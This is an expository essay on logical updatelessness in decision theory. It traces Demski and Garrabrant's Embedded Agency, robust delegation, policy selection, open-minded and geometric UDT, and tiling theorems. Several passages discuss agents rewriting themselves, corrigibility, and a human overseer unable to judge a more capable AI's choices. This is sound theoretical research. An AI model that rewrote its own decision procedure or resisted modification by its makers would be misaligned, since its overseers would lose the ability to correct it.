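Suppose Alice will play only once and sees a low card. Showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents, so if she decides after looking, she shows it. But if she would show a low card, Bob can infer that she has a high one when she hides it. Before looking, she would want to commit visibly to never showing her card, which halves her average loss.

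A mixed policy is also worse than never showing a low card. If Alice shows a low card with probability r and never shows a high one, Bob's estimate of the probability that a hidden card is high is 1/(2 − r), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars. That is 25 cents if she never shows a low card, about 33 cents if she shows half of them and 50 cents if she shows them all. Showing a low card saves her money in that round, but the more likely she is to show one, the more she loses on average.

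Demski and Garrabrant describe the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega, since it costs Alice 25 cents. In return, she loses 25 cents instead of a dollar when her card is high, but only if she would also have hidden a low one. An agent that follows UDT keeps its card hidden. The game shows more clearly than Nesov's version why the problem matters, because it requires only another player who draws sensible conclusions from silence, not an infallible being who hands out money.

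But the game requires no calculation. Alice learns the card by looking at it, and either card was possible. A logical version could let a distant digit of pi determine the card and give only Alice a computer fast enough to find the digit. Bob would be unsure of the digit, so he wouldn't have to imagine false arithmetic, which was the disputed step in Nesov's game of 2009. Alice would still need to judge her policies by some set of probabilities from before her calculation. Demski and Garrabrant don't discuss such a version.

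### An earlier self that doesn't know enough

Demski and Garrabrant then explain why UDT can't be the whole answer. UDT requires the earlier self to foresee every situation, but an embedded agent's earlier self can't, because the agent has to be able to think of new possibilities. They end the discussion of decision theory there, remarking that this is the problem of embedded world-models.

Their reason applies to more than calculation. An agent that had never thought of germs couldn't have planned how to respond to evidence for them, however good it was at mathematics. But the reason doesn't cover all of the difficulty in Omega's game. A player who hasn't calculated the digit can foresee both answers and choose a response to each, so the later self doesn't have to think of anything new. The player still lacks a reason to keep using the earlier probabilities after learning the digit, and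 a theory of how agents come up with new possibilities would not supply one.

In the section on embedded world-models, Demski and Garrabrant introduce logical uncertainty by comparing probability to a scale, with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that never stops growing. They mention logical induction as an early attempt at a theory of reasoning under this uncertainty. The passage discusses what an agent should believe, but not which of its successive beliefs it should use to choose a policy.

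Embedded Agency returns to conflict between an agent and its later self at the end of the same part. The usual defence of Bayesian updating is that anyone who updates in another way will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Embedded Agency takes this to mean that only Bayesian updating keeps an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday. Embedded agents can't do Bayesian updating, so they tend to "get into wars with their future selves". This problem leads into the discussion of robust delegation.

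In the card game, Alice updates on her card exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but she still wants something different after looking from what she wanted before. The betting argument doesn't apply here because it covers bets whose payoffs don't depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and Bob's guess depends on exactly that. So an embedded agent can conflict with its later self for two separate reasons. It can't be fully Bayesian, and somebody may be predicting it. Both reasons apply in the logical version of counterfactual mugging.

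### Garrabrant's case for robust delegation

Garrabrant had already connected the problem to delegation in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), dated 27 October of that year. When he first wrote the post, he called this group of problems "subagent alignment", and he changed the name later. His argument has five steps:

1. In the simple models where theorists can define updatelessness, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observation. It begins as powerful as it will ever be.
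2. One can therefore treat the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent. It chooses a policy, and its later selves follow the policy without thinking.
3. An agent that also learns logic has later selves who are smarter than it is. The first self isn't powerful enough to hold a policy that covers everything they might work out.
4. Instead of a simple policy, it has to choose a complicated program for them to run.
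5. It is therefore giving control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, which is what robust delegation is about.

To illustrate the third step, suppose the later self will learn the answers to ten yes-or-no calculations. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A policy assigns an action to each set, so with two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. With twenty calculations, a table of just one policy would have more than a million entries.

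But a policy can be a short rule instead of a table. "Pay if Omega asks" covers every possible result of every calculation in four words, and Slepnev's AI of 2012 needed to give its successor only one instruction. The argument from size is therefore strongest for problems in which no short rule does well and the later self has to use what it has learned. Omega's game isn't such a problem, but most realistic problems probably are.

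Garrabrant also put the point in terms of reflective stability, which fits Omega's game better. An agent is stable only if its past and future selves never want different things. In his view, this requires a single centre of control that lasts through the agent's whole life. The centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the much more powerful late agent has to keep optimising on its behalf. A player who has calculated the digit and refuses to pay has stopped optimising for the centre, since the player still understands the instruction but no longer sees a reason to obey it.

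Under the 2014 headings, this argument would have been harder to make. The Vingean reflection topic was mainly about whether an agent can trust a smarter successor's reasoning, and Slepnev's "stupid" agent had no quarrel with its successor's reasoning. Robust delegation is a wider heading. Demski and Garrabrant put value learning and corrigibility under it alongside Vingean reflection, so it also covers a successor that reasons well but doesn't do what its maker would have wanted. (Corrigibility is the problem of getting a successor to allow its makers to modify it.)

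Garrabrant repeated the underlying idea in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Robust Delegation* (2018). He wrote that choosing a successor can seem a strange thing to count as a basic part of agency, but looks more basic once one sees that an agent has to keep pursuing its goals as it changes. For an embedded agent, its future self is another part of the environment, and making a successor is no different from preserving its own goals. Demski added a note saying this to the post and to the text version. If this is right, every agent that learns by calculating is delegating to a successor, and logical updatelessness belongs under robust delegation as much as under decision theory.

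Demski and Garrabrant listed logical updatelessness only under decision theory, but there is no sign that Garrabrant had changed his mind about it. In the 2017 post he had already called it one of the central open problems in decision theory, and claimed only that one can view it as a problem of delegation. In the opening post of the series, Demski and Garrabrant also warn twice against reading much into the headings. After listing the four features of an embedded agent, they tell readers not to think of them as a partition, and after describing the four headings they add that these "are not four separate problems". A problem under one heading may be just as much a part of another.

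Demski and Garrabrant don't say why they put logical updatelessness in the decision theory section. The simplest explanation is that they explain UDT there, and readers need to know what updatelessness is before they can understand why it is hard to extend to logic.

### The passage on Vingean reflection

The problem comes up again under robust delegation, though not by name, as one would expect if the headings overlap. In MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the discussion of Vingean reflection starts with a robot trying to help a toddler. The toddler may be too confused to have goals that make sense to the robot, and the robot could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. In general, the helper has to be more capable than the one it helps, which makes the one it helps a poor supervisor.

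The next example is UDT. An updateless agent has to search through policies, which are functions from observations to actions, and there are far more policies than actions. The agent's earlier self has to do this larger search, even though it is less capable than the later self. The blog text calls this bad, and in the revised paper Demski and Garrabrant call it a major problem.

Demski and Garrabrant then offer Vingean reflection as a crisper way to state the difficulty, since the earlier self has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. This is close to the conclusion of Garrabrant's 2017 post, which they cite in a footnote here. That footnote is their only citation specifically for logical updatelessness. They also cite *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, but when introducing the five-and-ten problem, which corresponds to Garrabrant's first obstacle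 rather than his second, "No Updatelessness for Computations".

Demski and Garrabrant's reference page follows the order of these citations, so it lists the 2017 post on delegation under robust delegation and *Two Major Obstacles* under decision theory. A reader looking for literature on logical updatelessness under the heading that lists the topic would find a relevant post, but one cited for a different reason.

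Existing work on Vingean reflection is of little help to an updateless agent. Demski and Garrabrant say the results so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any plan above some threshold. UDT requires an agent to find the best policy, which is more demanding.

The problem comes up again in the discussion of how a successor could learn what its maker wants. One approach keeps the original agent involved so that it can keep giving feedback to the more powerful one. According to MIRI's blog text, the problems with updateless reasoning make this hard, because the original agent doesn't know enough. A possible response is to make the original agent more capable instead of building a successor from scratch. Christiano, for example, proposed simulating the original agent many times in a large tree, with each copy working on part of a problem. The original agent would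 then have to know how to divide problems up without setting off harmful calculations.

This last passage extends the difficulty to people. A person overseeing a much more capable AI system is like the earlier self, who must judge choices without the knowledge needed to understand them. The comparison is only partial, because the overseer's situation doesn't depend on a predictor and the overseer isn't asked to ignore anything they have worked out.

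### The 2014 and 2018 lists compared

The arrangement Soares and Fallenstein used in 2014 differs from the one Demski and Garrabrant used in 2018:

| | 2014 agenda | *Embedded Agency* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | One of four topics under "highly reliable agent designs" | One of the four main headings |
| Logical uncertainty | A separate topic in the same group | An open problem under embedded world-models |
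| Vingean reflection | A separate topic in the same group | An open problem under robust delegation |
| Logical updatelessness | Not listed | An open problem under decision theory |

Embedded Agency moved logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection down a level, from topics to individual problems within a heading. It added logical updatelessness at that same level, so the three nominally rank equally. Logical updatelessness gets less discussion, though, because the other two each have their own numbered part of the paper and it doesn't.

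The role of policy selection also changed. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein presented policy selection and logical counterfactuals as recent insights that pointed towards promising research. By 2018, Demski and Garrabrant regarded UDT as an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, and the open question was how to keep its advantages in an agent that isn't logically omniscient.

Demski and Garrabrant describe their text as largely a "refactoring" of the 2014 agenda, meaning that they reorganised its problems without changing much of the substance. Garrabrant said much the same in a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of *Embedded Agents*. The earlier text listed things that would be useful to understand about aligning AI, and the new one presented mostly the same problems as parts of a single mystery. Logical updatelessness is an exception, because it was not on the earlier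 list. Combining two of the old problems doesn't produce it either, since neither covered which probabilities an agent should use to judge its policies.

The new arrangement does make the connections easier to see. Demski and Garrabrant move from UDT to world-models because the earlier self can't foresee everything, and from world-models to delegation because a non-Bayesian agent comes into conflict with its future selves. A reader who already knows about logical updatelessness can recognise it in both steps. Demski and Garrabrant also link decision theory and delegation directly. An agent has to reason about its own future decisions, so its way of imagining alternatives has to deal with trust. It can't choose a trustworthy helper by relying on a correlation that breaks down once the agent acts on it, so trust also depends on imagining alternatives correctly. In 2014, decision theory and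 Vingean reflection had no such link.

### What the 2020 revision added

"Embedded Agency" gave logical updatelessness very little space in 2018. In the opening post, Demski and Garrabrant defined it once, in 30 words, and they named it again in the list of seven. The August 2020 revision kept both mentions. The revised paper runs to more than thirty pages before its references, and the phrase appears elsewhere only in the title of Garrabrant's 2017 post.

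Two passages in the revised paper discuss the problem of logical updatelessness without using the term, so counting only uses of the term understates the coverage. One, at the end of the decision theory part, explains why UDT needs an earlier self with complete foresight. The other discusses O → A under Vingean reflection. Each is roughly 100 words long.

*Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020), which announced the revision, lists the changes under each heading and includes none concerning logical updatelessness. Under decision theory, Demski slowed down the introduction to the five-and-ten problem and expanded two subjects from a few sentences each to full sections: problems that involve copies or predictions of the agent, and epsilon-exploration, in which an agent occasionally takes an unexpected action to learn what happens. The announcement also mentions a new distinction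 between imagining different actions and imagining different observations, and it refers to a discussion of counterfactual mugging at the end of the decision theory part as though that discussion predated the revision.

Demski expanded the text on the two subjects nearest to logical updatelessness. He lengthened the introduction to logical uncertainty to say more about why logic and probability don't fit together. He also rewrote the opening of robust delegation to put more emphasis on successors that are much smarter than their makers, and to describe the problem of staying stable through self-improvement. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) singled out six subjects with new discussions, including logical uncertainty but not logical updatelessness.

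According to the announcement, Demski was pleased with the revision because the old version had often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". The 30-word definition, which he and Garrabrant left unchanged, also fits that description. The announcement doesn't explain why they left it. They may have thought the problem needed too much background for an introductory text, or they may have had nothing new to report.

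### The list as evidence

The listing is good evidence that two researchers who had worked on the problem for years considered it unsolved, important and distinct enough to name. MIRI used the series as its main introduction to this research, so their judgment also had some standing within the institute.

The position of logical updatelessness at the end of the list is weak evidence about its priority, because Demski and Garrabrant don't rank the problems in their lists. It may come last because they thought it least important, or because a reader needs to know about the other problems first. Its brief treatment is similarly hard to interpret. Extortion and coordination are also on the list of seven, and neither has a part of its own.

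Demski and Garrabrant also say they treat these research directions as an intellectual puzzle, not as a strategy for making AI safe, and that in most cases they don't connect a particular problem to a particular failure of an AI system. In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, a reader asked Garrabrant what share of the alignment problem embedded agency represented. Garrabrant, who was then leading MIRI's agent foundations team, declined to say how much of each approach the field needed, because people might take his answer as an official statement. He didn't rank the problems within embedded agency either.

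The change since 2014 is also less informative than it looks in the table. Soares and Fallenstein had limited themselves to tractable topics. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to show readers what was confusing about agents in the real world, so they could equally well include problems that nobody knew how to begin. Logical updatelessness could therefore have been missing from the first text and present in the second even if everyone at MIRI had thought it equally important in both years.

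## Proposed solutions and what each one achieves

*Embedded Agency* names logical updatelessness as an open problem and offers no solution. Researchers had tried several approaches by then and have tried more since. In most, an agent chooses a policy while it knows little mathematics and follows that policy after learning more. The proposals differ on when the agent should choose and whether it may later revise the beliefs behind its choice.

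### An early agent that writes its successor

After his agent based on a universal inductor failed, Garrabrant considered strictly limiting the computing time an agent has to choose its policy. The agent would choose using any mathematical facts it could calculate within the limit. It would treat every harder fact as an observation, and its policy would assign an action to each possible result of the harder calculations.

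In Omega's game, an agent with a one-second limit adopts the policy of paying because it can't calculate the digit in time. When it later finds that the digit is odd, it follows that policy and pays.

For the early agent, choosing such a policy amounts to writing the program its later self will run. It can turn a table of responses into a program that does all the calculations and then looks up the action. It can also turn any program into a policy by treating the program's output as the result of one long calculation and doing whatever that calculation returns.

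Decision theorists on LessWrong already called such an agent "Son of X", meaning the agent that a follower of decision theory X would turn itself into if it could. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing a small sum. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes if it is already facing them, but if it hears of the game early enough, it rewrites itself to take only the closed box and so becomes the son of causal decision theory. Garrabrant concluded that a logically updateless version of X is the same as Son of X, as long as the agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself.

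Such an agent is stable almost by definition, because the early agent would have written a different program if it had preferred one. But a designer learns very little from this about what the program will do. The designer still has to work out what X would choose and then analyse the unfamiliar agent that results. Garrabrant also found the idea poorly motivated, since anyone with an independent reason to like Son of X would have given it its own name. One reader answered that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. That might reassure someone who already had a trustworthy X, but it doesn't help anyone find one, because a bad X would also choose a successor.

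Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011 under the name UDT2, raised the more practical difficulty of deciding how long the early agent may think. With too little time, its probabilities for mathematical statements may be so poor that it makes a terrible choice, and with too much, it learns facts it would have been better off not knowing when it bargains. If several groups are building AI systems, each also has a reason to cut its own system's thinking time below what would otherwise be best, so that its system commits first and the others have to adapt. Dai wanted to avoid this arms race but didn't know how.

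Garrabrant's construction turns a problem about decisions into one about trust, as does his later post on robust delegation. The construction does not improve the early agent's poor beliefs.

### An early market that chooses for a later one

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) examines whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle, reasoning about actions an agent doesn't take, would also solve the second. It assumes that the agent has axioms from which it can prove what it would have earned with a different strategy, and that it trusts those theorems at least as much as its own intuitions. Nobody has such axioms, so the paper could at most show that one open problem reduces to another. Later in 2017, *The Happy Dance Problem* reported that UDT was hard to define precisely even for ordinary uncertainty, where researchers had thought it was simple.

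Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, settled for something cruder. He let an early stage of a logical inductor decide how to use a later stage. On day n, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the prices of that day to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action.
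3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments with other policies.
4. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the prices to the policy, and takes the action the policy returns.

The list has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy, but slowly, because an agent that compares a great many policies often picks one whose value it has overestimated. If the list is short enough, a trader can make money by betting against all the top-rated policies at once, which corrects the estimates. Demski thought that a suitable rate of growth existed but didn't work it out.

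With a logical coin, the agent learns to pay as long as the market of day f(n) is too weak to calculate the coin's outcome. Suppose n is 1,000,000 and a market can calculate Omega's digit from day 1,000 onwards. If f(n) is the number of digits in n, the market of day 7 determines the choice. That market can't calculate the digit, and if it assigns probability one half to each parity, the agent pays. If f(n) is a tenth of n, the market of day 100,000 determines the choice. That market can calculate that the digit is odd, so the agent refuses.

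A slower f therefore makes the agent pay on more coins, but the market of day 7 has had hardly any time to learn which policies are sensible. Demski considered this a real trade-off, since an agent that pays on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on choosing f. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he explained that the first stage can't choose f because its beliefs are too poor for it to recognise these problems.

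Another commenter, Richard Ngo, suggested adding a layer, so that day f(f(n)) decides how to use day f(n), which decides how to use day n. In the illustration, day 1 would then be in charge of day 7. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a logically updateless decision theory, replied that they had tried something similar. Each extra layer gives more protection against learning too much, but the earliest layer also makes sillier decisions.

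Policy selection does solve a version of the game that the agent loses by being the better predictor. In this version, the predictor runs its own inductor for more than f(n) days but for less time than the agent does. It fills Newcomb's closed box if it is at least 95% sure that the agent will leave the open one. If the agent chose on day n, it could see exactly what the predictor would do and would take both boxes. But it chooses its policy on day f(n), when it is still uncertain what the predictor will do and can see that this depends on its policy. It therefore selects a policy of leaving the open box more than 95% of the time.

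Some facts are harder to keep out of the early market. Suppose a creator switches an agent on only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will plant them if the early market's prices don't yet reflect that the agent exists. But if the market's axioms describe the agent, or if the market has received any sense data, its prices may already reflect the agent's existence when the market chooses.

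No choice of f helps with the Troll Bridge problem. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. If the agent has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it will cross only as an experiment, and the troll will blow up the bridge. So if one can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the proof then exists. Once the early market finds it, the agent crosses only as an experiment, and every explosion seems to confirm that it was right to stay away. A slower f only delays this, because f has to keep growing. Demski had not checked the argument in detail but was fairly sure of it.

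The agent also can't change its policy. Demski expected that one could prove the agent wouldn't want to switch to another that runs equally fast, since it could work out what that policy would do and do the same. But this requires a policy sophisticated enough to look for better ones, and nothing in the method guarantees that the early market will pick such a policy.

Eighteen months later, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) was more doubtful. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the agent's early beliefs, but they would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent puts off any choice it isn't ready to make. A thin logical prior might have had this property, but nobody had found one.

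He worried most about what happens when two such agents meet, since each would like to commit first so that the other has to adapt. The game of Chicken illustrates the danger. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In this example, if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if they crash, both lose 10. If each driver's early beliefs give the other a 95% chance of swerving, going straight has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, while swerving has an expected value of −0.05. So both commit to going straight, and each loses 10 in the crash.

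Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An agent that chooses a whole policy has more options to compare than one that chooses an action, and the race leaves it less time to compare them. Agents usually settle on an outcome that suits them both by learning from real or imagined experience, but these agents choose before they have learned anything. Unlike a single agent and its later selves, which can share a prior, two agents have no reason to start from the same one, because they have set aside the experience that would have brought their beliefs together.

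Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about observations, but being updateless about mathematics no longer seemed to make sense to him. He was uneasy about treating the two so differently. He mentioned the possibility of an agent that learns to behave updatelessly in the cases UDT gets right, without starting from a fixed prior.

### A prior that the agent may revise

An early choice does less harm if the agent can correct the beliefs behind it. In July 2023 Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author writing as SMK proposed open-minded updatelessness. The agent still chooses policies by a prior, but it may change the prior if it becomes aware of a possibility the prior left out, or if it concludes from philosophical reflection that the prior was badly chosen. One of the three later summarised these two reasons in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The first addresses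 the objection in *Embedded Agency* that an earlier self can't foresee everything, but that reason doesn't apply to a player who had considered both parities of the digit from the beginning.

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, went further, arguing that an agent should sometimes give up on possibilities it had considered all along. In his example, Omega comes back every week, refers to the same coin toss, which the player lost, and asks for another $100. Had the player won, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. An agent that follows UDT pays forever, because the odds in its prior never change. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 to benefit a world that doesn't exist. Demski expected many readers to feel uneasy by then, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

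He also argued that UDT can stop an agent from learning which situation it is in. An agent needs a broad prior to learn much, and a broad prior contains strange possibilities. If the agent gives a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update, it will refuse Omega on Earth to earn the lizards' reward, however much evidence it gets that it lives on Earth.

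Demski therefore considered a condition he called Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. For example, an agent might always use its beliefs from 52 weeks ago. If Omega keeps referring to one coin, the agent pays for a year, $5,200 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the year-old beliefs never include the latest result, so the agent keeps paying.

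Applied to calculations, this is very close to policy selection, which also relies on the agent's beliefs from an earlier day and moves that day forward as time passes. It has the same weakness, because the agent pays on a digit of pi only if it couldn't have calculated that digit a year earlier, and the condition doesn't settle how long the delay should be. Demski did not fully endorse the proposal and presented it mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning.

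The obvious objection is that an agent that ever updates has a reason to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. Demski replied that nobody had proved that UDT itself lacks this motive, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. He also imagined designers who want to build an AI system that uses UDT with the same prior as humans, and who have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the system to find out which candidate was right rather than act forever on a mixture of the two. He argued that people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

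#### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski's essay also contains a sketch in which the possible worlds bargain with each other, so that no world can demand unlimited sacrifices from the rest. Omega comes five times, always about the same coin, and the player starts with $500. The player maximises the product of the final wealth in the two worlds:

| Times the player pays | Wealth if the player won the toss | Wealth if the player lost | Product |
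|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The player pays twice and then refuses. An agent that maximises expected value pays all five times, since each payment adds $4,950 on average.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) developed the sketch into a definite rule. The rule divides the prior into hypotheses and calculates the payoff under each if the agent simply updated. These payoffs are the fallback if bargaining between the hypotheses fails. The agent then selects the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback.

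In his example, an AI system must learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows, with even odds at the start. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If the system learns which one humans value and then makes it, it averages 95. Always making rainbows averages 50, so an agent that follows UDT will choose to learn.

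But human values might also cover what happens in the world where humans turned out to value something else. Then always making rainbows is worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they don't, so it averages 100, while learning still averages 95. An agent that follows UDT therefore makes rainbows whatever it finds out. The bargaining rule doesn't allow this, because always making rainbows is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis, which is less than that hypothesis's fallback of 90.

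One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer on these assumptions. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if humans valued puppies. He also acknowledged a technical flaw in the rule. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities, any gain under one is a loss under the other. The product is then at best zero, and the rule can't distinguish an improvement elsewhere from no improvement.

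Demski didn't apply the 2025 rule to Omega's game, but the answer would depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate hypotheses, the agent keeps to the fallback, which is to refuse, because paying would leave the odd hypothesis $100 worse off with nothing in return. If one hypothesis covers both parities, the agent pays. The five-visit example avoids the refusal only because its fallback leaves each world with nothing, whereas an agent that updates would keep its $500.

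Open-minded updatelessness treats the problem as a question about beliefs, namely which prior should govern the agent's choices. It has not yet produced an agreed answer. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), a short reference entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes it as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating. The entry lists only the 2023 proposal and Demski's two essays.

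### Theorems about agents that trust themselves

Demski said in 2024 that nobody knew whether an agent following UDT would want to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proved that under certain assumptions it would not. The paper studies tiling, which is when an agent approves of successors built on its own design. Earlier work had mostly studied agents that rely on proofs, for which Löb's theorem is an obstacle, while the new theorems are about agents that maximise expected utility.

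In their model, an agent receives an observation and takes an action. Some actions rewrite the agent by fixing in advance how it will respond to other observations. Each of these actions has a fake version that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might hold a soldering iron to its own circuits without switching it on.

The first theorem covers UDT 1.1, Dai's later version, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Under Policy Fairness the two have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation,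 so it never has to trust a later self whose choice it can't predict.

The other two theorems cover UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses a response to one observation at a time and remains uncertain about its other responses. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green button and a red one, and forgets the first press, though it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r). It presses red if r is above two thirds, and may get $5 when it could have had $10.

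The second theorem excludes such traps by also assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of the policy's responses also looks at least as good as the agent's own response when the agent considers it separately. Together with Policy Fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites it. But the result depends almost entirely on Policy Coordination, which comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

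The third theorem explains more. It assumes Limited Self-Modification, meaning that each rewriting action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and can't set off further rewriting. The argument then compares rewriting one later response with leaving it alone:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewriting the response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it and having had the new response all along.
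2. This can't be worth more than the best available pair of responses, one for now and one for later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than making the best choice now and leaving the later response to a search for the best pair, even though the agent doesn't know what the search will select.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that a later self choosing by itself will select the same response as that search.
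5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0. So leaving the later self alone is at least as good as rewriting it.

Here the agent trusts its later self because of how that self decides, without predicting what it will do. Demski and colleagues still thought the third step was too demanding, because the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as highly as if it already knew the choice. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

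None of the three theorems covers learning by calculation. All three use ordinary probabilities and a fixed set of observations, and the agent never discovers that something it thought possible contradicts arithmetic. The last part of *Understanding Trust* discusses that case but offers only conjectures.

One of its examples suggests how a solution should handle a bad prior. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and first lets the player watch some practice tosses. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what the player would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the player should learn from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the player might have seen, the player should ignore them and always pay. An updateless agent can therefore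 act as if it had updated whenever the predictor holds the evidence fixed. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reaches a similar conclusion. Demski and colleagues hoped that an agent could treat calculations the same way, which would limit the damage from poor early beliefs, but they didn't know how to achieve this.

It isn't clear what counts as an observation either. Thinking for longer changes an agent's beliefs in ways that its observations of the world can't explain, and a set of known statements no longer sums up what it knows. Demski and colleagues therefore proposed treating the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation. For a logical inductor, that means all its prices. But a statement that spells out all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any statement that has a price today. Sam Eisenstat suggested assigning probabilities to these long statements so that today's price for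 anything equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by probability. For example, if "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today and will cost either 90 or 10 cents tomorrow, the two possible lists of prices must each have a probability of one half. Moving from one day's prices to the next is then an ordinary Bayesian update, which UDT can decline to make.

The rule is too weak by itself. An inductor could satisfy it by being certain that prices will never change, and would then assign zero probability to every change that did occur. Demski and colleagues conjectured that adding further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem. One is that an agent that believes a general law should also believe every instance of it, even those too long to have a price. They reported that Demski's 2023 work with Soto had produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but not a very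 good one, and no tiling theorem.

### Reasons to give up the goal

Several people have concluded that nobody should want full logical updatelessness. *Doubts about Updatelessness* compares Omega's game to a test of what you would do if someone had altered your beliefs so that you expected the moon to crash into the Earth. You probably can't control what that version of you does, and judging you by it is unreasonable. On this view, policy selection or rewriting one's own code may handle the difficult cases, but no principled solution exists because there is no fact about what would follow if a digit of pi were different.

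In 2024 Soto argued, without relying on impossible worlds, that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and strategic commitment. An agent that learns a digit of pi may find it useful in many situations, including some it couldn't have foreseen. But once the digit affects its actions, it can no longer coordinate with the self that would have found a different digit. Soto thought this trade-off mattered most in bargaining. In Chicken, a driver who looks first and then responds sensibly will avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can refuse to swerve.

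Soto argued that the same problem arises if the agent learns everything first and decides afterwards what to use. If that decision depends on the new information, an opponent can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is already updateless. He accepted that only a completely updateless agent never benefits from a chance to commit itself, but such an agent has to fix its prior while it still knows very little. He had no general rule for which facts an agent should let influence it, and thought the answer would vary with its prior.

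Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. In his account, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that situation. An agent that does this never needs to stay ignorant, because learning something can't put it in conflict with its past self or with the selves it might have been. Knowledge could be harmful only if some agent deliberately punished others for having it, and the punishing agent would lose by doing so.

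Soto agreed that an updateless agent can take in any information, but he worried that its prior determines beforehand which information will change its actions, and may do so badly. Two updateless agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash. Yudkowsky's account fits the physical coin well, because the earlier self knew everything relevant except how the coin would land. When the uncertainty is about a calculation, the account requires an earlier self whose wishes are worth following, and neither policy selection nor the 2025 conjectures have supplied one.

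One reader of Soto's essay questioned whether refusing to pay is unstable. Under sophisticated choice, a standard philosophical account of planning, an agent foresees what it will later do and plans around it. Such an agent expects to refuse Omega, refuses, and so never departs from its plan. Dai answered that it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it could do so before the coin toss. That is a defect only if one wants an agent that has no wish to change how it decides, as MIRI's argument for updatelessness requires, and not just one that keeps to its plans.

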